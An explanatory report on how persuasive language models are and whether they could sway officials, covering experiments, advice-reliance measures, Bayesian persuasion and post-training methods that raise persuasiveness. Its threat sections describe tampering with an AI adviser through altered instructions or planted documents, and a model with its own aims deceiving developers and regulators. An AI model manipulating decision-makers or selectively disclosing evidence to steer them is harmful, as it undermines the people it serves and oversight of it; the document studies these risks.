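# How persuasive language models are, and whether they could sway high-stakes decision-makers

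## What persuasion is and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Most research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of it uses typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that these models moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The participants were paid members of an online survey panel and had no power to decide the policies they discussed. It is much less clear whether the same systems could sway a minister weighing a military strike, or a control-room operator with two minutes to act on an alarm. Researchers have seldom tried to persuade people in such jobs, and have mostly measured how they use advice.

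A language model is a program that produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves by giving it examples to imitate, or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. People then use prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language, to direct the finished model without changing anything inside it.

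Prompting and post-training can both be used to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used prompts as simple as "Be as persuasive as you can", which anyone could write. Their post-training required many recorded conversations with known results. They trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also trained a second model, on about 56,000 conversations, to predict how much a given reply would shift the other person's view. The system drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

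### Where the concern came from

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned that highly persuasive AI could change the information around people so much that it would contribute to a loss of human control over the future. They defined AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system changes what its users believe, and deliberately left out intent. Their definition therefore covers one of their examples, in which Google did not intend to persuade anyone. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient. This is a single anecdote, but Lemoine was a professional whose job was to examine the system.

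In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Two months later OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four catastrophic risks it would track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. It graded the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model at the low level is about as persuasive as a poor article, and one at the medium level matches a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a typical stranger. A model at the high level has the influence of a "country-wide change agent". At the critical level, a model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI described as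 a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI said it would not release a model that was still at the high level after safeguards.

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, and the scale mixes the cost of persuasion with its strength. The lower levels mostly concern cost, because one actor can reach millions when persuasive text of ordinary quality is nearly free. Only the critical level concerns strength against a single person who has good reasons to resist, so it is the level relevant to ministers and commanders. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has since moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. Altman's concern has also shifted. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about a deliberate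 takeover.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and advice

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. The persuader is the party trying to bring about the change, and the persuadee is the person they are trying to influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses a narrower definition, limiting the term to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts deception, capturing attention and building relationships, which is partly why Linch rates today's models as less persuasive than the experiments alone would suggest.

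*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but a persuader can also manipulate without saying anything false, for instance by playing on someone's fear or guilt. The paper's definition of persuasion excludes coercion, which works by threats or irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Including manipulation makes the definition suitable for studying high-stakes decisions, because lies can change a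 minister's decision too.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes advice, by contrast, as information from a person or an algorithm that does not have to advocate for anything. For example, a forecasting program that displays an expected river level is giving advice. An engineer may well act on it, although the program isn't arguing for a position.

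These categories are harder to apply than to define. Suppose a minister must decide whether an ageing dam can stay in service over the winter, and asks an AI system for a two-page briefing. Every sentence in the briefing is true. It gives ten years of clean inspections, the cost of closure and the number of homes that depend on the dam for power, but omits a recent report of seepage.

The briefing offers relevant facts and no emotional appeal, so it looks like rational persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues accept can do harm when the listener lacks some of the facts. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but that person has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. They also count misrepresentation as manipulation, and two pages that leave a false picture of the dam arguably misrepresent it. Much seems to depend on what the minister takes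 the document to be. If it is headed "the case for keeping the dam open", it is open advocacy, and a competent minister would ask for the other side. If it is headed "summary of the evidence", it creates the false belief that nothing important is missing. Simon's test gives a similar answer, because the minister can inspect the reasons given but not one that was left out. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Fact-checking would not settle the case, since it finds false claims and this briefing has none.

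The minister is an example of a high-stakes decision-maker, meaning a person whose single decision can cause or prevent large harm. Commanders, clinicians and plant operators also qualify. The decision matters more than the rank, so the term includes a junior operator alone on a night shift but excludes a head of government making a minor decision. Regulators have begun to single out such people. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition of harmful manipulation that lists them as targets alongside large populations. A system can influence them as an outside persuader that approaches them or as an adviser they consult.

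### The standard experiment

Most researchers who study AI persuasion use the same basic design, and Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between models and expert humans is a good example. Each persuadee first answered three questions about how much they agreed with a policy statement, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was their score. Software then randomly assigned each person, on arrival, to either a persuader or a control group. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, typically about 14 minutes, and nobody told the persuadee whether the other party was human. Afterwards, the persuadee answered the same questions again.

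People in the control group also talked with a chatbot, but about a neutral, nonpolitical topic. Answering the same question twice can shift an answer a little, and so might chatting for a quarter of an hour. This kind of control, called an active control, lets researchers subtract such effects. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average before they start, and a difference afterwards larger than chance would produce must come from the persuasive conversation.

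In a hypothetical study, 400 people rate their agreement with the statement "The motorway speed limit should be lower". Then 200 of them talk to a persuasive model, and the other 200 serve as a control group. Both groups start at an average of 40. The model group finishes at 52 and the control group at 42. The model group moved by 12 points, but the control group also moved by 2, so the persuasive effect is 10 points. Published analyses apply the same idea using a regression that also adjusts for each person's first rating and the issue under discussion.

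A different 400 people would have given a slightly different answer, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Suppose that, after adjusting for first ratings, individual scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(15²/200 + 15²/200) = 1.5 points, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 7 to 13. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval accounts only for chance variation between samples, so even a narrow one doesn't show whether ministers respond as survey volunteers do.

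A 10-point shift is an average change in people's attitudes, and does not mean that a tenth of them changed sides. Simon likens a shift of that size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The average could come from everyone moving by 10 points or from one person in five moving by 50. It cannot show whether a particular official facing a yes-or-no decision was close enough to switching for persuasion to change the outcome.

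Preregistration means recording the planned outcomes and analyses in a public archive before collecting any data, so that researchers cannot try twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four main experiments but not the follow-up survey months later, so the follow-up deserves a little more caution. They also checked who had dropped out, because if people who dislike being argued with leave halfway, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group was. Between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees left before the final rating, too few to explain the gap between the models and the humans.

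### Attitudes, actions and lasting change

Giving a rating on a scale takes little effort, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action instead. Models argued for real petitions, and people were then asked whether they wished to sign. Those who agreed could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, accept updates from the organisation behind the petition and click to sign. Anyone who gave up along the way counted as not having signed.

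The unit of an effect depends on the outcome measured. If 30% of a control group sign a petition and 45% of the group the model tried to persuade do, the effect is 15 percentage points. Unlike an attitude effect, this figure counts people, since 15 more in every hundred signed. An attitude effect cannot be used in place of it, because in the petition study the versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

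Researchers measure whether a change lasts by asking the same people the same questions again later. They waited a month in the study of post-training and prompting, and five to ten months in the contest with expert humans, by which time most of the effect had gone. How long a change needs to last depends on the decision. A view that fades within a week is of little use to someone who wants to change a government's policy for years, but it can affect an irreversible order that a commander gives in the next ten minutes.

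### Reliance on advice

Studies of advice start from a different set-up, the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes a first estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise. Reliance on advice, which psychologists call the weight of advice, is the share of the distance that the judge travels:

reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a duty engineer expects a river to crest at 4.0 metres, a forecasting system predicts 5.0, and the engineer settles on 4.4, reliance is (4.4 − 4.0) ÷ (5.0 − 4.0) = 0.4. Ignoring the system would score 0, and copying its figure would score 1. People tend to favour their own judgement, and averages often fall between 0.3 and 0.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, reports 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert.

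The average can hide large differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 could come from judges who ignore the advice 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%. The difference is serious in a control room. If the advice is badly wrong, ten operators who each move a third of the way towards it will all make moderate errors, but if three of them adopt it fully and the rest ignore it, those three will make very large errors.

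The formula can also give misleadingly large values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the system had said 4.1 metres and the engineer had moved to 4.2, reliance would be 2. Researchers commonly reduce values above 1 to 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and some discard cases where the gap is very small. The formula doesn't work for a choice with no middle option, such as whether to shut down a reactor, because there is no numerical distance between the answers. Researchers can instead measure how often people switch from their first answer to the machine's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

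Relying heavily on advice is a fault only when the advice is bad. Bailey and colleagues note that when two estimates are independent and about equally good, it is rational to give the advice half the weight. Most people give it less. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or failing to look further, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Researchers can detect it only where they know the output was wrong.

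No formula converts reliance into a persuasive effect, because they measure different things. A persuasive effect is the difference between a group that met a persuader arguing for one side and a group that did not. Reliance measures how far one person moves towards a figure, which may have come with no argument. An operator who copies a number off a screen without checking it scores 1, which is full reliance.

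## How persuasion could reach a high-stakes decision

Either an outside persuader or an adviser may be working for someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that the question now is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI persuasion (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). For high-stakes decisions, there are four main possibilities.

### Four routes

A hostile actor, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, could use a model to persuade an official, for example by writing to them under a false name for months. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards those with AI expertise, money and personal data. They also say that banning commercial persuasion tools could leave states and criminals with the ability. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, but the research organisation FAR.AI reports a critical gap in these safeguards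 in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, which examines whether models will attempt such persuasion.

An attacker could instead tamper with an AI adviser that the official already uses, for instance by changing its instructions or planting a false document among those it reads. The official would then have no unfamiliar source to be suspicious of. The model may not need to be especially persuasive either, because the official is in the habit of following its advice.

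On the third route, the company that supplies the AI adviser slants its advice. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that names a restaurant that has paid for "airtime" when its user asks what to have for dinner. They then imagine the same chatbot asking about a televised debate and steering the user towards doubting one candidate. A ministry's AI purchasing assistant could favour its supplier's business partners in the same way, and nobody outside the company would easily notice.

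In the fourth route, a model with aims of its own influences the people who judge it, including the developers who decide whether to release it and the regulators who could restrict it. Blake Lemoine's work on LaMDA had this structure, although nobody has shown that LaMDA had any aim. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat or as one example of the general difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Barnes guessed that almost all the catastrophes that a failure to do this might cause would involve some deception, and that societal-scale persuasion would play a significant part in about a quarter of them. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong forum post, names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, because their products already reach so many people and so much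 software.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about these routes comes down to five premises:

1. Language models persuade better than people do.
2. The skill works on experts and officials as well as on the public.
3. A model has access to the person who decides.
4. Changing that one person's mind changes the outcome.
5. Colleagues, procedures and other checks do not catch the error.

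The argument works only if all five premises hold. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 17%. How much each premise matters also depends on the route. For example, the first matters much less for a tampered adviser than for a stranger's email.

### Whether models persuade well enough

The first premise has the most direct support, because models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in controlled experiments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this advantage extends to the hardest kind of persuasion, which is getting people to act against their own self-interest. A reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this. Persuading a minister to approve an unsafe dam would be persuasion of this kind, unlike persuading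 a volunteer to give a few pence to charity.

Linch is sceptical too, and rates current models between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. That is well short of Linch's "peak human" tier, whose examples from diplomacy are Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that progress may be slow because persuading others has long helped people to survive and reproduce, so evolution may have brought human minds close to the limit of persuasive ability, but not of mathematical ability. The commenter is unsure of this, given how persuasive models already are.

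One reply, from Linch, is that experimenters have to follow ethical rules that an attacker would ignore, so a model free to lie might do better than the published results. A more important reply is that the argument also works with a weaker first premise. Lobbyists, aides and confidence tricksters of ordinary ability already change officials' minds, so a model that only equals them would still be a threat if it could work on thousands of people at once. The danger would then depend more heavily on access.

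### Whether the skill works on experts

The objection to the second premise is that experts know too much to be swayed by a chatbot. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that even ordinary people are not gullible, since they favour their own experience over what others tell them, change their views only slightly when they learn something new, and tend to be too sceptical of true news. An official who has spent twenty years listening to lobbyists should be even harder to persuade.

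But Simon and Altay also accept that most people change their minds radically when someone shows them a clear solution to a logical or factual problem. They think early evidence suggests that language models persuade by giving facts and answering the listener's specific objections. If so, whoever selects the evidence could take advantage of an expert's respect for it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how large that opening is when the persuader cannot lie and the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader wants. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The same calculation applies to an adviser and an official.

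Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a dam is unsafe, and will close it only if that chance is at least 50%. The adviser wants the dam closed whether or not it is safe, and can choose which inspection to run, but must report the result truthfully. Across 100 such dams, 30 of them unsafe, the minister would close none without an inspection and 30 with a perfect one.

The adviser does better with a cruder inspection, perhaps one that flags any seepage above a very low limit. It flags all 30 unsafe dams and also 30 of the 70 sound ones, so the chance that it flags a sound dam is 3/7. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the minister's belief after a flag is:

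P(unsafe given a flag) = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the minister to close all 60 flagged dams, so the minister acts 60% of the time, even though every report was true. No other inspection could get more dams closed, because at least half of the closed dams must be unsafe and only 30 unsafe dams exist. In general, the largest share of cases in which an adviser can get an official to act is the official's starting belief divided by the certainty the official requires.

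The minister gets nothing from this advice. Leaving every dam open would have been the right decision in 70 cases out of 100. With the crude inspection the minister is also right in 70, closing the 30 unsafe dams and leaving 40 sound ones open. A perfect inspection would have produced 100 right decisions. (A 50% bar implies that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which real ministers might dispute.)

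Officials are harder to sway when they need more certainty before acting. A minister who had to be 90% sure would close at most 33 dams, only three more than the truth justifies. Robertson extends the prosecutor example to a loss-averse judge, for whom a wrongful conviction hurts more than a correct verdict pleases. If it hurts twice as much, the judge needs to be 75% sure, and the prosecutor's success rate falls from 60% to 40%. However, some emergency decisions have a deliberately low threshold. If a commander starts at 6% suspicion and would raise an alert at 10%, a slanted adviser has a 60% success rate, the same as with the minister's original threshold.

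Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser commits to an inspection in advance, that the official can see which one it chose, and that the official receives the result undistorted. They show that an adviser who cannot commit never gains more, so 60% is an upper bound for a rational official. A language model partly meets these assumptions, since its training and instructions give it a fairly fixed way of reporting across many cases, but officials usually cannot see that way of reporting. A minister who mistook the crude inspection for a perfect one would close every dam it flagged, so an adviser could get all 100 closed by flagging them all. The 60% limit therefore holds only for officials who understand how their adviser selects what it reports.

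The theory also covers tampering. *Persuasion via weak institutions* analyses a central bank whose official report a political leader can sometimes replace, while the firm reading it cannot tell which version it has. In the dam example, suppose an adviser is perfectly accurate except for the 10% of the time when an attacker controls it and always flags the dam. It will flag 37 dams in 100, of which 30 are unsafe, so a flagged dam still has an 81% chance of being unsafe. The minister is right to act on the flags, even though this closes seven sound dams. Even if the minister knew about the tampering, it would be rational to follow the flags until the attacker controlled the adviser about 43% of the time.

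The economist Karthik Tadepalli applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, and Cheng and You (2025) tested whether language models behave as it predicts in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They had language models argue for claims from debate datasets and rewarded them when the listener's stance moved toward the claim. Stronger models shifted the listener's stance more and adapted what they disclosed in ways that fit the theory. With further training on the task, a small model with about three billion parameters performed comparably to much larger ones. However, the listeners were also language models, and the 45 human participants only judged whether those listeners' reactions were reasonable. The experiment shows that models can learn to disclose selectively, but not how well this would work on a minister.

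### What changes when time is short

Officials do not do the calculations that Bayes' rule requires, and they calculate even less when they are in a hurry. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, a person examines the arguments and relates them to what they already know, a process called elaboration. On the peripheral route, the person relies on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. For example, when a Treasury Secretary proposes a tax rise, one listener might go to the library and rework their own tax return under the new rules, while another might support the plan because of who proposed it.

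Motivation and ability determine which route a person takes. A minister in an emergency has plenty of motivation, but Petty and Cacioppo note that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to assess a message may still have to rely on the credibility of its source. Distraction, lack of knowledge and lack of time all reduce ability. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), describing a related theory called the heuristic-systematic model, write that careful thinking requires enough knowledge and time, while judging by a communicator's credentials requires much less of either.

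As a decision-maker runs out of time, the quality of the arguments should matter less and the cues around them, such as the source's credentials, should matter more. This should help a trusted adviser much more than an outside persuader. A stranger's message comes with no credentials, and according to Petty and Cacioppo, people who can neither assess a message nor find a cue keep their original view. A control-room system's years of reliable service are a powerful cue, so an attacker who has tampered with the system may not need a good argument. Giving many arguments may also help the attacker, since a model can list fifteen reasons in a few seconds and the operator has no time to test any of them.

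Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes changed by the peripheral route to fade sooner and give way more easily to counterarguments, but an official could issue an irreversible order before either happens. They also expect such attitudes to predict behaviour less well, so some officials who seem convinced may still not act.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) criticise the division of persuasion into two processes, weighing arguments and following cues. Following a cue can be reasonable. A warning system's track record, for example, is evidence about whether its alert is correct, and an operator with two minutes to decide may have no better evidence. Experiments on professionals who receive faulty AI advice are therefore a better test of whether AI could sway high-stakes decisions than studies of attitudes.

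### Whether the model has access

Persuaders have to reach their target, and senior officials have staff whose job is to keep strangers away. Simon and Altay make a similar objection about voters. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that AI can match human persuaders per person when an experiment forces people to listen, but that reaching people is costly. They also cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information.

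These figures matter less when an attacker has only a handful of targets and can spend a great deal on each. A model that an official consults for advice already has the official's attention. A model can also reach a minister who has never used a chatbot, if a junior official used one to draft the minister's briefing. Staff who would block an unwanted email would pass that briefing on. Access is therefore a serious obstacle for an outside persuader, but a much smaller one for a model that officials or their staff already use.

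### Whether one changed mind changes the outcome

If we know how officials' views are spread, we can work out how many of them an average shift of ten points would tip into acting, for example by closing a dam. This would address the reasonable objection that nobody makes such a decision because of an average shift.

Suppose, hypothetically, that officials' support for an action follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that an official acts only if their support is at least 25 points above the group's initial mean. That threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 15.9% of officials already meet it. If persuasion raises everyone's support by 10 points, the threshold is only 15 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, above the new mean, and about 27.4% meet it. The shift changes the decisions of nearly 12 in every 100 officials.

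With a threshold 50 points above the mean, the same shift would raise the share only from 2.3% to 5.5%. Both calculations assume that everyone shifts by the same amount. If the people closest to acting had already heard the arguments and hardly moved, fewer would cross the threshold. For an attacker who doesn't know where a particular official stands, the percentages are roughly the odds of success. Even in the first case, the official would most likely stay on the same side.

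Many decisions also need more than one person's agreement. A minister answers to a cabinet and often a court, so the fourth premise is weakest for major policy decisions. It is strongest for a plant operator on a night shift, who can open a valve without asking anyone.

### Whether checks catch the error

Organisations protect important decisions by requiring several approvals. In a second hypothetical example, three people must all approve an action, and each wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals. If they make their mistakes independently, all three approve a bad proposal in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, or 0.8%. If all three copy the answer of the same model, which also wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals, 20% get through, 25 times as many. Even if each person copies the model only half the time and otherwise judges independently, about 4.4% get through. Each approver still wrongly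 approves 20% of bad proposals, so an organisation that tested them one by one would not detect the added risk.

A truly independent check does much better. Suppose the minister in the dam example also orders a separate test, which is right 80% of the time. A reassuring result lowers the minister's belief that a flagged dam is unsafe from 50% to 20%, so the dam stays open. For every 100 dams, closures fall from 60 to 30 and mistaken closures from 30 to 6. An adviser who knew about the test could redesign the inspection to get about 43 closures. But the minister would have closed 38 dams based on the test alone, so the adviser adds only about 5 closures, compared with 60 when there was no test.

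Rival advisers can have a similar effect. Suppose a second adviser wants every dam kept open. A minister who is exactly 50% sure needs only a little contrary evidence to decide against closing, so the second adviser supplies it. The first adviser then has reason to produce more evidence of danger, and neither can take back what the other has revealed. In theory, this continues until the minister knows the truth and closes 30 dams. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that competition tends to increase the information revealed when every adviser can produce any kind of evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that the effect is ambiguous without that condition. Two chatbots that read the same incomplete file would probably not meet it.

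Laboratory evidence agrees with the theory so far. In their experiment *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single adviser blurred the evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted, and that the people being advised went along with it. Two competing advisers revealed more in total. Choosing between advisers may help too, even when the official consults only one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) proves that if advisers are even slightly unsure what their rivals want, the person choosing among them receives the whole benefit of the information. An operator with two minutes to decide, however, does not have time to make advisers compete.

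Some sceptics doubt the whole chain because they think no persuader is all-powerful. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a version of this view from the author's friend, who compared power to an efficient market. The friend argued that software stays broken until someone repairs it, but people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author replies that Lenin and Napoleon took control of nations with only human abilities, and that an AI could support many human allies at once and drop the ones who failed.

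I find the reply only partly convincing, since it draws on the careers of people who succeeded, and the post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Making many attempts does help. If an attacker approached 200 officials and had an independent 1% chance of swaying each, the chance of swaying at least one would be about 87%. But the attempts would not stay independent for long, because the first official to report a suspicious approach would put the others on guard. Making many attempts also helps only if the attacker can make use of any one of the 200 officials, since the chance of swaying a particular minister is still 1%.

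## Opinion experiments and what makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025, was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues, and checked the 466,769 factual claims the models made. They tested how a model's persuasiveness depends on its size, extra training, its instructions and personal data about the listener. The answer affects who could build a dangerous persuader, because anyone can write a prompt but only a few companies can train the largest models.

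### The British experiments

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. These add up to 76,977, but some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people. This is why some accounts correctly give the number of participants as 76,977 and others as about 42,000.

The participants were all British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The sample wasn't representative of the country, although the main results hardly changed when the researchers weighted it to match the census by age, sex and education.

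Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message moved their opinions by 6 to 7 points on the 100-point scale. Conversation added another 2.9 points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 with its larger model GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If officials respond as these volunteers did, an official who never talks to a chatbot but reads a paragraph that one drafted would get most of the effect.

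A month later, the researchers again questioned people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four. David Rand, a senior author, put it at around half in an interview in The Star's *Studies* (2025), but the paper's figures are lower.

Larger models were only a little more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation, the researchers' measure of size, added about 1.6 points. The pattern was similar among open models, which anyone can download and retrain, when the researchers gave them all the same basic chat training. Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, whose developers each do their own post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), both probably much larger. It also beat the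 August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two versions differ only in post-training, as far as outsiders know. That gain is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in pre-training computation would add. OpenAI's methods are not public, and the gain may have been a side effect of training for something other than persuasion.

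### How persuasion post-training works

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive, first by having them imitate successful conversations. They predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They then trained open models to reproduce the persuader's messages. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps many of those conversations had gone well because of the listener, so copying the persuader's words could not reproduce their success.

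The second method was to send the most promising of several draft replies. Researchers call the model that scores the drafts a reward model, and the team trained it in three steps:

1. They took conversations from the first experiment, in which they knew the person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns and so on, so that the reward model could learn to judge an unfinished conversation.
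3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which discouraged it from simply memorising the examples.
In new conversations, the reward model chose among 12 drafts at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment. With this method, nothing inside the persuader has to change. Across two open models from Meta's Llama family, it added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9. That gain of about half is in line with the maximum of 51% that the paper gives for post-training, and it brought a model small enough for a good laptop level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on an effect of 9.8.

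The likely reason for the difference is that heavily trained commercial models write much the same reply each time, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If the persuasive value of candidate replies follows a bell curve, picking the highest-scoring one improves on a random pick by about:

gain = accuracy of the scores × spread of the replies × 1.63

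Accuracy is the correlation between the scores and the replies' true value, and spread is the standard deviation of that true value. The multiplier, 1.63, is how many standard deviations the best of 12 random draws lies above the average. With an accuracy of 0.5 and a spread of 2 points, the gain is about 1.6 points (0.5 × 2 × 1.63). Halving the spread halves the gain to 0.8. Drafting 20 replies instead of 12 raises the multiplier only to 1.87, so extra drafts make up for little of the lost variety.

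Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the small Llama model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. The method also needs tens of thousands of conversations with known results. Nobody is likely to have such data for ministers or reactor operators, so an attacker would have to hope that what persuades survey volunteers also persuades them.

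### Instructions, personal data and facts

Instructing a model takes far fewer resources than training it. The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random, including the basic "Be as persuasive as you can". In others, they told the model to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, point out that similar people agreed, or draw out the listener's views before arguing, which political campaigners call deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

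Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. On average this added 0.4 points, and no version added more than one point. This gives less reason to fear that a system could work out an official's psychological weak spot from a profile. Tailoring may still help, because even a model without a profile could respond to the objections a person raised during the conversation. Also, no model received the kind of file that an intelligence service might hold on a minister.

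The researchers think factual claims explain most of these results. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that raised it also raised persuasion, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

This evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but they couldn't vary the number of claims on its own. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. The estimated correlation across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be very strong or quite weak.

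### The cost in accuracy

Most of the models' claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and on a sample of claims its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the models were usually less accurate when they were more persuasive.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
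|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt asking for facts instead of basic prompt | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (two most persuasive models, against all other prompts) |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as the small Llama model, and was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5.

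But false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. Rand's explanation, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, from AISI, the British government institute that led the work, gives the same explanation as a possible one.

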